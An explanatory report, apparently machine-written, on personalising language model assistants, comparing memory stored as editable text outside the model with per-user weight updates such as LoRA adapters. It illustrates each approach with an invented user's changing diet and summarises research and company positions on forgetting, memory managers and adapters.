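# Personalising language models: learning about users in external memory or in model weights

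## What an assistant learns about a person and where it can keep it

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to the individual using it, so that two people who make the same request, such as for a dinner recipe, each get an answer that suits them. To do this, an assistant must learn something about each person and keep it between conversations. Developers can store this information outside the model, as text or records that a program looks up later, or they can train the model further to store it in the weights. Researchers and companies disagree about which works better. The choice matters to users partly because it affects whether anyone can read or remove what an assistant has learned about them.

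### Context and weights

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training sets the weights, and a company that puts a model into service normally freezes them, so nothing a user types changes them. All users then share one base model, which is the trained model before it has learned about any particular user.

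Unless a user is famous enough to appear in the training text, the model's information about them comes from the context or from weights that someone has changed for that user. The context is the text the model reads before it answers. It consists of the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and anything that other software has fetched and placed there.

The context has a limited size. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of how its Gemini assistant handles personal data, Venkatachary (2026) gives a limit of one million tokens for the Gemini 3 models and notes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Developers therefore keep most of the material in an external memory, a store outside the weights, and use retrieval, in which a program searches the store for entries relevant to the current question and copies only those into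 the context. Venkatachary calls this selecting and condensing "context packing".

A little notation helps to show what is in dispute. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, write a personalised assistant as a policy

π(a | s, h, p)

which is the probability of an action a (a reply, say, or a call to a search tool) given the state of the task s, the assistant's internal state h, and a representation p of what this user prefers. Drop p and the formula describes an ordinary assistant that treats everyone alike. The formula leaves open where p sits, and that is what the two camps disagree about.

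### Three things about Ana

Ana, an invented user, is the example throughout. In March she tells her assistant that she is vegetarian. In June she asks for short answers during working hours. In September she mentions that she now eats fish.

Xu and colleagues sort preferences in two ways. A preference is explicit if the user states it and implicit if the assistant has to infer it from behaviour. It is topical if it concerns what the user likes or cares about, and behavioural if it concerns how the user communicates and reasons. Ana is an easy case because she has stated all three of her preferences. An assistant that had only noticed that she never asks for recipes longer than half an hour would have to guess why. Her diet is topical and her wish for short answers is behavioural. Xu and colleagues describe behavioural preferences as often stable across tasks and topical ones as more dependent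 on context. Ana's are nearly the other way round, since her diet applies to every meal until she changes it, while her wish for short answers depends on the time of day.

Ana's September message is the difficult one because it amends what she said in March without cancelling it. For example, she has not said that she eats chicken.

In external memory, each message becomes a line of text. Anthropic's *Importing and exporting your memory from Claude*, a help page for people switching assistants, suggests writing the date of saving followed by the content. Ana's first entry might be "[12 March 2026] - Is vegetarian." When she asks in October what to cook, the retrieval program fetches the lines about food and places them ahead of her question, and the base model reads all of this text. If the search finds the March line but misses the September one, the model suggests lentils again.

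A more careful system would revise the old line when the new message arrives, so that the store holds one entry recording that Ana eats fish but no meat. OpenAI describes this kind of revision in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, where a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. None of this changes the model's weights. In this report, "symbolic learning" means improving an assistant by writing and revising readable entries while the weights stay fixed.

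### Gradient updates and the LoRA adapter

To put the same information into weights, a developer has to train. A training example pairs an input with the output that the developer wants, for instance a request for a quick dinner with a recipe for chickpea curry. The training program runs the model on the input and works out how probable the model makes the wanted output, token by token. It then computes, for every weight it is allowed to change, whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability and how steeply. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Finally the program moves each of those weights a small step in the helpful direction. This is one gradient update, and in symbols it looks like this:

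θ ← θ + η ∇ log P(y | x)

Here θ stands for the trainable weights, x for the input, y for the desired output, ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, and η for the step size. Training repeats the update over many examples.

Training a model to remember that a user is vegetarian changes a great many of its weights by tiny amounts, rather than storing the fact in a separate entry. In an ordinary model, those same weights also help produce answers about tax law and Portuguese grammar. Most of the later disputes about weights, over forgetting and deletion, stem from this.

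Changing all the weights for every user would also mean storing a whole model for every user. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, that is 350 gigabytes a copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller way to adapt a model, and it has become the usual one. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter:

W' = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is far smaller than both d and k. Given an input x, that part of the model now produces Wx + BAx, apart from a constant that scales BAx, the adapter's contribution. Training updates only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

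LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size in GPT-3, can have a rank as high as 12,288. The product BA has a rank of at most r, because A reduces the input to r numbers and B turns those numbers into a correction. With r = 1, the adapter can only add one fixed pattern, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The full matrix contains about 151 million numbers, whereas A and B with r = 4 contain 98,304 in total.

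Hu and colleagues found that a rank as low as one or two could be enough on GPT-3, and in one set-up with a rank of four they cut the storage needed for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But they were adapting the model to tasks, such as turning questions in English into database queries. Such a task is one skill with many instances, whereas learning about a person means keeping many loosely connected facts, some of which contradict each other over time. Their result makes it practical to give every user an adapter, but it does not establish that so small an adapter can hold what matters about someone.

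A per-user adapter is a pair of matrices, A and B, that a developer trains on one person's data and loads only when that person writes. In practice, there is one pair for each adapted matrix. Information about a user stored in any model weights, including adapters, is called parametric memory. Here are Ana's three messages in both forms.

| What Ana tells the assistant | Entry in external memory | Training examples for her adapter |
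|---|---|---|
| March: she is vegetarian | [12 March 2026] - Is vegetarian. | Requests for recipes, restaurants and shopping lists, each paired with an answer that contains no meat or fish |
| June: short answers during working hours | [9 June 2026] - Wants short answers during working hours. | A question with a weekday-morning time in its context, paired with a two-sentence answer; the same question at eight in the evening, paired with a full answer |
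| September: she now eats fish | [20 September 2026] - Now eats fish. | Food requests paired with answers that sometimes include fish and never include meat |

One sentence from Ana is enough for a memory entry, but a person or, more likely, another program has to expand it into a range of examples before it can train an adapter. If the June examples include no evening ones, nothing in the training discourages short answers at all hours. In September the developer must either drop the March examples that excluded fish and retrain from the start, or keep training the existing adapter and hope that the new examples outweigh the old. External memory is less demanding, but the model can act on "working hours" only if the context also contains the time.

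### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on new material can erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. The idea goes back to an experiment that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a small neural network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People also forget old material when they learn something that competes with it, but they do so gradually. Ratcliff soon found the same rapid forgetting in other networks. French attributes it to the network's single set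 of shared weights, which also lets the network generalise to cases it has not seen.

These numbers don't predict how much Ana's assistant would forget. The 1989 network was tiny and had no prior training, whereas a modern language model has had an enormous amount. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington in which the interference disappeared when a network was first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain. However, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of research on present-day deep networks, still describes them as almost completely unable to learn continually, so one has to measure how much a personal adapter forgets.

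French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg measured forgetting by timing how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. Often it relearned very quickly, so some of the old learning must have survived, though later work found cases in which it had not. A personal assistant's forgetting is therefore hard to measure from its answers alone, because a fact can disappear from them and still leave a trace in the weights.

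Personalisation may also reduce the model's general ability. After training on Ana's recipes and two-sentence replies, the model may write worse code than the base model does. Freezing W does not prevent this while her adapter is loaded, because the BA term applies to her programming questions as much as to her questions about dinner. But because W is frozen, unloading the adapter or subtracting BA restores the base model.

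The model may instead lose earlier facts about Ana herself. The September examples about fish train the same A and B that encode her June request, so afterwards she may get long answers at eleven in the morning. Or the new examples may weaken the exclusion of meat along with that of fish. Both are cases of interference, in which a change made for one fact or user alters the output for another.

Training on one person's data can harm other users only if they share the weights that change. If a company trained one set of weights on everyone's conversations, Ana's switch to fish could affect the recipes a stranger receives. With per-user adapters it cannot, because no one else's requests pass through her A and B. Harm to other users is therefore a reason to object to shared training, but not to per-user adapters.

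External memory cannot undergo catastrophic forgetting in the proper sense, because no weights change, but it can fail in ways that a user would find hard to distinguish from it. Venkatachary acknowledges that someone may tell Gemini they don't usually eat steak and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The entry may be missing, the search may have failed to retrieve it, or the model may have had it in context and failed to apply it. Venkatachary also acknowledges that the system may mistake a relative's tastes for the user's own when a household shares an account.

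### Where the large assistants keep it

According to their makers, the big consumer assistants in late 2026 personalise mainly through external memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can draw on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from the chat history, and the 2026 system builds on that. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves what it learns as separate plain-text topics and can also use retrieval to search old conversations. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as a sample instruction. All three companies let users view and edit at least part of what is stored.

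Google has stated more plainly than the others what stays in context and what goes into the weights. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which announces a feature connecting Gemini to a user's mail and photos, gives the example of a licence plate. Gemini finds the number in a photo when the owner asks for it, and Google says it trains its systems to locate such information, not to learn the number itself.

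Conversations can also affect the weights through general training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) likewise allows the company to train generative models on saved activity. This training changes the base model that everybody shares and is meant to improve the product in general, so any effect of Ana's diet on the model would be incidental. None of the three companies describes training a separate set of weights for each consumer, though some start-ups are now pursuing that approach.

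## The case for learning in external memory

Storing information about users as text outside the model suits a company that serves millions of people from one set of frozen weights. Some developers go further and argue that learning itself is better done in text than in weights. Letta made this argument in its December 2025 essay *Continual Learning in Token Space*. The company's founders also created MemGPT, an early system for managing a model's limited context.

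Letta starts from a definition. Two copies of the same model can behave like different agents if their contexts differ, so the weights alone do not determine what an agent does. Letta therefore describes an agent as a pair,

(θ, C)

where θ is the weights and C is the context. Tasks reach the agent one after another over months or years. Each has a loss, a number that measures how badly the agent did, and the aim of learning is to keep the sum of these losses low. Research on continual learning has mostly pursued that aim by changing θ. Letta proposes to leave θ alone and change C, which it calls learning in token space. For Ana's assistant, that means better entries about her diet and her working hours, and the same base model as everyone else.

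### What Letta claims for text

Much of the argument for external memory is that people can read it. If Ana's assistant keeps suggesting lentils in October, she can open the store, find "Is vegetarian" and see why. If the same fact were stored in an adapter, a developer would have to ask the model many questions about food and infer from the answers what the training had done. However, reading an entry only shows what the base model may receive, not how the model will use it, as Google's steakhouse example illustrates.

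Letta also calls forgetting trivial, since it only requires deleting the tokens, and points out that a developer can save versions of a text store, compare them and go back to an earlier one. Letta's own *Context Repositories*, released in February 2026, stores memory as a folder of files under git, the version-control system programmers use to record changes to code. If an edit in September wrongly dropped Ana's rule about meat, the history would show the change, and someone could restore the rule.

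Letta concedes that a developer could in theory roll back weights too, but considers modern models too large to copy at every update. That is a good objection to retraining whole models, but a weaker one to per-user adapters. Hu and colleagues got an adapter down to 35 megabytes, and at that size a developer could keep dozens of old versions of Ana's. It would be harder to undo September's training while keeping what October's added on top of it. With git, a developer can usually reverse one old edit and keep the later ones.

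Letta's main argument for external memory is portability. Any language model can read Ana's entries, whereas an adapter's matrices fit only the base model they were trained on. Upgrading the base model therefore means training a new adapter, which is possible only if someone kept the training examples. How well one model's notes work for another in practice is a separate question.

The essay's remaining claim is that written feedback can carry more information than the rewards often used to update weights. Developers often update weights by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a single number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If Ana writes "too long, I'm at work", she has said what was wrong and when it matters. A reward of 0.2 contains neither piece of information, and the training program would need many attempts to infer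 them. This contrast doesn't apply to all training. The gradient update described earlier also uses a rich signal, because it learns from every token of a complete wanted answer, but somebody has to write that answer.

Letta has a commercial interest in keeping memory outside models that other companies own. According to Letta's *Pricing*, the company sells hosted agents with 50 mebibytes of storage per memory repository for $20 a month. Still, the essay acknowledges that models reason worse over very long contexts, and it predicts that developers will eventually distil some memories into weights, for efficiency and closer personalisation. The text store would then supply the training data, for instance as invented conversations based on its entries. Letta therefore disagrees with those who favour learning in weights mainly about where a memory should first be stored, and about which copy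 people should rely on when the model changes.

### Symbolic learning and the analogy with training

"Symbolic learning" is an old machine learning term for methods that work on explicit symbols and rules rather than training neural networks. Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, applied the term to language model agents. They wanted to improve agents built as a chain of model calls, each with its own prompt and tools. Until then, engineers had mostly tuned these agents by hand. Their method copies neural network training part by part. Each call in the chain corresponds to a layer, and the call's prompt and tools correspond to the layer's weights.

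The agent first works through an example while a program records every input and output. A language model then reads the record and writes a criticism with a score, which Zhou and colleagues call the language loss. The model works backwards from the last call to the first, writing notes, called "language gradients", on what each call should have done differently given what the following call needed. Finally, the model rewrites the prompts, the tools or the chain itself. An instruction about how boldly to rewrite serves as the learning rate, and the program restores the old version if the score on the example falls.

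The results varied a good deal by task. On competition mathematics, the method raised the score of an agent built on GPT-3.5 from 23.8% to 38.8%, and of one built on GPT-4 from 56.0% to 60.7%. On a coding test, the GPT-4 agent's score rose only slightly, from 85.0% to 85.8%. These are old models, and none of the tasks involved learning about a person.

Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025), in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, spell out the same analogy for a single model. They treat natural language as a system of symbols whose meaning lies in the model's internal representations. Learning changes the prompt and a stored collection of critiques. A judge, usually another language model, finds and describes an error, and the description takes the place of the gradient. One pass through the training problems is an epoch, as in ordinary training.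 Collecting several critiques before revising the prompt corresponds to gradient accumulation, in which a program sums the gradients from several examples before updating the weights.

The parallel describes the procedure well, but it does not extend to guarantees. A small enough gradient update makes the wanted output more probable, but a critique may not, because the judge may be wrong, the model may misread the judge, or the new prompt may fix one answer and spoil two others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no convergence guarantee or well-defined objective, and that it could oscillate. But the method allows more freedom in choosing a judge, which could be a set of written rules or Ana, because nobody has to compute a derivative through it.

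Their experiment offers little support either way. They took 100 mathematics problems, gave the model worked solutions to some it had failed, and tested it on the rest. This is much simpler than repeated criticism and revision. With ten training problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 64 out of 90, but with thirty it fell from 47 to 45 out of 70. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in four of five trials, by between four and seven percentage points. The test sets are so small that a few problems decide each result.

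The analogy with training matters less for personal memory than for mathematics. A program can record that Ana eats fish without gradients or epochs, since she only has to say it once. The difficulty is deciding how to update the existing entries in response.

### The loop, and Ana's three messages

Memory systems differ in their details, but many run the same basic loop. *MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for building and training such systems, divides it among an extractor, an updater and a retriever. With storage details and feedback included, it goes like this:

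1. After a message or a session, a model picks out anything worth keeping and writes it as a short statement.
2. A program searches the store for existing entries on the same subject.
3. A model in the role of memory manager reads the statement beside those entries and chooses one of four operations: add an entry, update one, delete one, or change nothing.
4. The program saves the result with its date and a pointer to the conversation behind it.
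5. When the user asks something, retrieval copies the relevant entries into the context.
6. The base model reads them and answers.
7. If the user objects, the objection goes back to step 1 as new material.

The date and the source matter because the manager can make mistakes. The prompt in *MemGuard* (2026) gives the manager the time of the conversation. The system in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) also archives each stretch of dialogue word for word, so someone can check an edited entry against what the user wrote.

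Here is the loop at work on Ana's messages, with a complaint added in October.

| Message | Related entry found | Operation | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March: she is vegetarian | None | Add | [12 March 2026] - Is vegetarian. |
| 9 June: short answers during working hours | None | Add | [9 June 2026] - Wants short answers during working hours. |
| 20 September: she now eats fish | The March entry | Update | [20 September 2026] - Eats fish but no meat. Vegetarian until then. |
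| 4 October: she rejects a prawn recipe, because she meant only fish | The September entry | Update | [4 October 2026] - Eats fish but no meat or shellfish. Vegetarian until September. |

Systems are likely to diverge in September. A manager that treats the new information as a contradiction will delete the March entry and add "Now eats fish", and nothing in the store will then rule out roast chicken. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this mistake in a simpler case. A user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and, in a later session, another called Scout. An untrained manager treats the second dog as a correction and deletes Buddy's entry, when it should have updated the entry to include both dogs.

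Designers try to prevent this with cautious written rules. In *MemSkill* (2026), the starting instructions require the manager to keep still-valid details when it merges entries, to delete only on explicit evidence, and to do nothing if uncertain. Under the *MemGuard* prompt, a manager that is unsure whether to add or update should add, so that it doesn't overwrite valid history. Ana's store might well then keep both "Is vegetarian" and "Now eats fish", and the base model would have to reconcile them if the search found both. The update in the table is also risky, because Ana never said that she still avoids meat, and the entry now states the manager's inference as fact.

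Such decisions are rare. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) rebuilt the manager from *Memory-R1* without its special training and ran it over 1,400 sessions from 40 personas. Of 65,411 operations, 89.3% were "no change" and 7.8% were additions. Updates and deletions together made up less than 3%. A manager could therefore be very accurate overall and still mishandle most cases in which a user changes their mind. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, avoids this problem by scoring additions and deletions separately. It also reports the share of a system's deletions that removed entries that should have stayed.

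It is less clear how much the extra operations help. In *AtomMem* (2026), removing the update operation substantially reduced performance on every benchmark tested. Removing deletion made little difference, which the paper attributes to tasks in which facts accumulate without conflicting. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) casts more doubt on the loop. Its survey of earlier results found that systems that only add entries often outperform those that also revise them. In its own test, allowing updates and "no change" made the stored memories less precise, probably because the manager altered some entries wrongly. The paper still recommends both operations. Ana's diet is the kind of conflicting fact that *AtomMem*'s tasks mostly lack, so neither paper's results show whether a system could do without deletion for her.

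The last step of the loop can also fail. In one test from Letta's *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents*, a 2026 comparison of models, an agent's memory already held three dated corrections about office orders when another complaint arrived. Anthropic's Fable 5 turned them into a general rule, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna appended a fourth correction beneath the other three. Luna's memory then held an accurate record of the complaints, but the agent had not learned much from them.

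### Storing the facts as a graph

External memory can also be a graph of short facts. *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (Sun, Du and Chen, 2024), an early version for personalisation, stores each fact as a triple made of an entity, a relation and another entity. In the paper's example, a user has a vegetarian dog, so the program removes (Dog, Enjoy, Meat) from that user's graph and adds (Dog, Enjoy, Vegetable), without changing the model's weights.

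The method has a numerical objective, which brings it closer to real training than criticism in words. For a question q, the probability of the answer a that the user wants is

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | q, z) · P(z | q)

where the sum runs over the triples z in the graph. P(z | q) is the probability of retrieving a triple for this question, and P(a | q, z) is the probability that the model gives the wanted answer once it has read that triple. Ordinary training would raise P(a | q) by adjusting weights. Sun and colleagues raise it by changing which triples exist.

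When the user corrects an answer, the model proposes several relations (five in the experiments) that could link the subject of the question to the corrected answer, each giving a candidate triple. The program then measures how probable the corrected answer becomes when each candidate, or each existing triple about the subject, is in the context. It adds the most helpful candidate, removes the least helpful existing triple, and repeats until the model gives the corrected answer with enough confidence. A greedier program could answer this question by deleting every triple about dogs and inserting one perfect triple, but it would damage the answers to other questions because it would also delete (Dog, Is, Animal).

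For Ana, a graph works well if the extractor splits "vegetarian" into (Ana, Avoids, Meat) and (Ana, Avoids, Fish), because her change in September then removes only one triple. If it stores (Ana, Is, Vegetarian), the graph has the same problem as the text list. Her wish for short answers during working hours is hard to store as a triple because it has a condition.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on facts that contradict reality, which stood in for personal ones. With the graph, Llama 3 8B preferred the user's answer in 94.6% of cases, compared with 54.4% for fine-tuning a single layer, the best of five methods that change weights. On reworded questions, the graph reached 86.9% and the best rival 54.7%. The comparison left out a per-user LoRA adapter. The set-up also assumed that someone had already labelled the entities in each question, which makes retrieval much easier than it would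 be in a live assistant. In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) have since described structured memory as continual learning in token space, which is Letta's phrase. They object that training entangles knowledge with skills.

### Training the memory manager

In many memory systems, a general-purpose model picks each operation from written instructions, and nothing tells it whether its earlier choices turned out well. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from such hand-written rules to managers that learn by reinforcement. Yan and colleagues were among the first to attempt this. They write the manager as a policy,

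(o, m′) ~ π(· | x, M)

which takes a new piece of information x and the related entries M, and produces an operation o with the new text m′. A program applies the operation to the store. A separate answering model, frozen at this stage, then uses the store to answer a question whose correct answer the researchers know. The manager's reward is 1 if the answer matches exactly and 0 otherwise.

In the better-performing of their two training methods, the manager tries several operations on the same input. Each receives an advantage,

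A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Gradient updates then make operations with a positive advantage more likely. In the case of the two dogs, a question about how many dogs the user has earns nothing after a wrong deletion and 1 after a correct update. Nobody has to label the operation itself.

Yan and colleagues needed only 152 questions to train their system. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, an automated judge gave the version built on Llama 3.1 8B a score of 62.7, compared with 45.7 for Mem0, a well-known memory system with an untrained manager. Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model, so the trained manager can't be credited with the whole difference. Using reinforcement learning may also matter less than training the system in some way. A version trained only to imitate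 examples from GPT-5 scored 58.8, and with a different base model the two training methods scored almost the same, at 61.5 and 61.1.

Later systems separate the memory more cleanly from the model that uses it. *DeltaMem* (2026) tests memory systems with the same fixed answering model, so that differences in their scores come from the memory. The exception is *Memory-R1*, for which it reports the scores that Yan and colleagues obtained with their trained answering model. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* trains one manager to both update and search the store, and leaves the user's task to a separate agent. The manager can only read while searching, so a question from Ana cannot change what the store holds about her.

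A single reward at the end of many memory updates gives little information about which updates helped. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model compare successful and failed attempts and write a checklist of what good memory requires. Part of the checklist applies to all users, and part is specific to one user. For Malia, a simulated user whose tastes change often, the checklist treats preferences more than two conversations old as stale. During training, a frozen copy of the model is given the checklist. Words in a memory update get extra credit if the checklist makes them more probable, but only when the final answer was right.

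The system scored 76.8% on PersonaMem, a benchmark of simulated users whose preferences change. The best rival scored 67.5%, and the system without its user-specific part scored 70.3%. However, Han and colleagues had trained the system on PersonaMem questions, and its lead was smaller elsewhere. On PersonaBench with no added noise, it scored 33.6, while plain retrieval from the raw history scored 32.2.

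The design also stores what it learns in both text and weights. Once training ends, the system no longer uses the checklists. Han and colleagues explain that the effect of the user-specific rules has passed into weights that all users share. Malia could still read her preferences in a summary, but the system's judgement about how quickly they go out of date is in the weights. That judgement was learned through a gradient update guided by the kind of scalar reward that Letta cites as a drawback of learning in weights.

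Letta has since moved in the same direction. In a June 2026 essay, Letta concedes that general-purpose models are poor at writing memories. The memories become vague after repeated revision or stay too specific to be useful, and they often fail to change behaviour consistently, even in the model that wrote them. Letta proposes a specialised memory model. An agent works through a series of tasks with its text memory (the inner loop), and reinforcement learning adjusts the memory model's weights according to how well the agent did (the outer loop). The memories themselves would stay outside the weights, where any model could use them.

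Letta expects future agents to learn in context in ways that people cannot understand, using extreme compression, new languages and internal numerical representations instead of ordinary sentences. Ana could still delete a memory store written this way, but she could not read it to find out why her assistant keeps suggesting lentils.

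## The case for learning in the weights

The start-up Engram trains new memories into weights from the start, whereas Letta would first write them as text and perhaps train some into weights later. Two of Engram's founders, Jessy Lin and Dan Biderman, explain their approach in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a 2026 podcast interview conducted by one of Engram's investors. The Engram lookup table, a component of a language model, is not this company's product.

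Engram (2026) announced its launch in June with $98 million in funding and Microsoft, Notion and the legal software company Harvey as early partners. It trains a separate model for each team, mostly by fitting various kinds of adapters to the team's documents and conversations. It does this training before anyone asks about the material.

### Notes, colleagues and capitals

Biderman says people should keep taking notes at work. But he says they also return the next morning with a sense of how things should be done and where to look, while today's assistants return with only their notes.

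One of his complaints is that an assistant with an external memory has to search it and read the results for every question, even one it answered yesterday. Biderman expects people to generate tens of millions of tokens a day before long, and he thinks searching that much text would be expensive and would also confuse the model. The interviewer asks whether caching, which saves a model's processed version of a text for reuse, would solve this. Lin grants that it would to some extent. But caching doesn't help the assistant find the right text. Biderman considers this the main weakness of retrieval, since the assistant has to know what to look for. Suppose Ana asks for help planning a weekend in Porto. A search for "Porto" finds nothing about her diet, which the assistant needs to know to choose the restaurants that will make up half the plan.

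The founders also argue that much of what an experienced colleague knows isn't in any single document. After several years at a company, people know what the team cares about, how hiring really works and who should handle which problem. Hardly anyone writes this down, so a search can't retrieve it. Biderman thinks a model can pick it up implicitly by training on the traces the work leaves behind.

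Lin's more fundamental argument is that a model needs some knowledge in its weights to combine ideas. Asked why a model couldn't look up facts and save its weights for reasoning, she replies that it won't get very far if it has to stop and fetch a basic fact at every step. It needs to have internalised some things to build more abstract ideas from them. A model trained on a team's work might read about one person's research and mention a related project that nobody had asked about. Lin believes such associations can only happen in weights, because a search returns only what someone searched for. Biderman offers a thought experiment in which OpenAI has a week to prepare a model for a mathematics Olympiad. He says it is obvious to anyone who has trained models that OpenAI would gather data and start a training run rather than catalogue all the textbooks.

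The Olympiad is a favourable example, though, because mathematics has a huge amount of material and answers that a program can check. Ana has supplied only three sentences, with no answers to check against, and Lin acknowledges that much of what people want from an assistant is ambiguous and hard to score. Lin's claim about associations also seems too strong. If a developer puts a short profile of Ana into every context, the model will have her diet available when she asks about Porto, with no search or training. This stops working once the profile is too long to include every time, which happens much sooner for a company with ten years of documents than for one person. Engram has started with teams, partly because they have collected more material and kept it in better order, although Biderman expects the technology to reach personal computers and phones eventually.

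Both founders concede limits to this approach. Engram always works on the assumption that some knowledge stays outside the weights, and Biderman calls the question of what to internalise "an unsolved problem". He would write down the number of a hotel room from a year ago but would imprint the password to his home. He notes that capitals rarely change, but many other facts change all the time and are hard to imprint in weights. Ana's diet is hard to classify by this test, because it might have stayed the same for twenty years but changed in September and again in October. Biderman also admits that it is hard to keep training a model on new data without destroying it, and that Engram needs access to the weights, so its method is easiest to apply to open models.

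Gwern's *guardian angel* describes an assistant that learns to produce one person's work at a higher quality than that person could, and argues that prompting a frozen model will not create a useful assistant of this kind. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports that another start-up, First Person Labs, came out of stealth in November 2026 with the aim of personalising models further than ChatGPT's memory or the notes of Anthropic's Claude Code do. The company could pursue that aim with either external memory or weights, so the aim doesn't show that it shares Engram's approach.

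### One adapter per user

Researchers were training personal adapters before Engram existed. An early and much-cited method is One PEFT Per User, from Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, of which LoRA is one kind. The method works like this:

1. A developer trains a base model (Llama 2, with 7 billion weights) on a task using data from other people. For film tagging, this teaches the model what a tag looks like. The developer merges the result into the base model and freezes it.
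2. For each new user, the developer attaches a fresh adapter and trains it on that user's history. If the history consists of pairs, such as a film description and the tag the user chose, the description is the input and the tag is the wanted output. If it is only text, such as old tweets, the model practises predicting each next token of the user's own writing.
3. When the user makes a request, the program loads that user's adapter onto the shared base model.

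The method can also use retrieval, with the program copying relevant past items into the context both during training and afterwards. For each training example, it retrieves only earlier items, so that no training example includes information from later in the user's history.

Tan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an adapter. The first is ownership, since a person could keep the adapter and use it without sending their history to the provider with every request. They acknowledge that adding retrieval gives up some of this privacy. The second is what they call behaviour shift, where retrieval needs a past case that resembles the present one and sometimes there isn't one.

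They tested the second claim by leaving each user with only the 100 past items least similar to the question. On a task of guessing which of two papers a researcher would cite, the score of a model given one retrieved item fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, which was worse than using no personal information at all. The model with an adapter scored 68.3% either way, apparently because it had learned something general about the researcher that didn't depend on a close match. When the task was to rewrite a tweet in the user's style, however, retrieval from the least similar items still did slightly better than the adapter alone.

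The method's best versions, which combine the adapter with retrieval or with a written profile, beat every baseline on all seven tasks, as the paper's summary reports. The full results show that the adapter does less well on its own.

| Task and measure | No personal data | Four retrieved items | Adapter alone | Adapter and four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
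| News categories (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headlines (word overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Titles of academic papers (word overlap) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets (word overlap) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

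Putting four items from a user's history in the context worked better than the adapter on five of the seven tasks. On citations, a short written profile of the researcher scored 75.6%, higher than either method. The users were also unusually well suited to training, because Tan and colleagues chose the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. The average history ranged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product ratings, and Ana would have to talk to her assistant for a long time to build up a similar one.

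### Training on questions about past conversations

An adapter trained on someone's behaviour may pick up their habits without retaining anything they said. *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) introduces PLUM, a method meant to make the model remember the conversations themselves. PLUM is designed to address the difficulty that each conversation happens once, in one wording, and so provides a single training example.

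PLUM therefore has the model read a finished conversation and write as many reasonable questions about it as it can, some open ("What did we discuss about ...?") and some yes-or-no. The model then answers them with the conversation in view. It also writes questions about related topics that never came up, to which the answer is no. For Ana's March conversation, one question might ask whether she had discussed her diet (yes) and another whether she had discussed food allergies (no). Magister and colleagues found that without these negative examples, the model said it had discussed every topic it was asked about.

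The program then trains a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on one conversation at a time. It goes through that conversation's questions ten times before moving to the next, after which a developer can throw the conversation away. The loss is

L = H(fixed prompt) + 10 · H(question and answer)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model finds the correct tokens improbable. Every example opens with the same instructions, and with an ordinary unweighted loss the model learned those instructions well and not much else. Accuracy was then 41.0%. Multiplying the second term by ten raised it to 81.5%, close to the 83.5% that Magister and colleagues obtained with retrieval.

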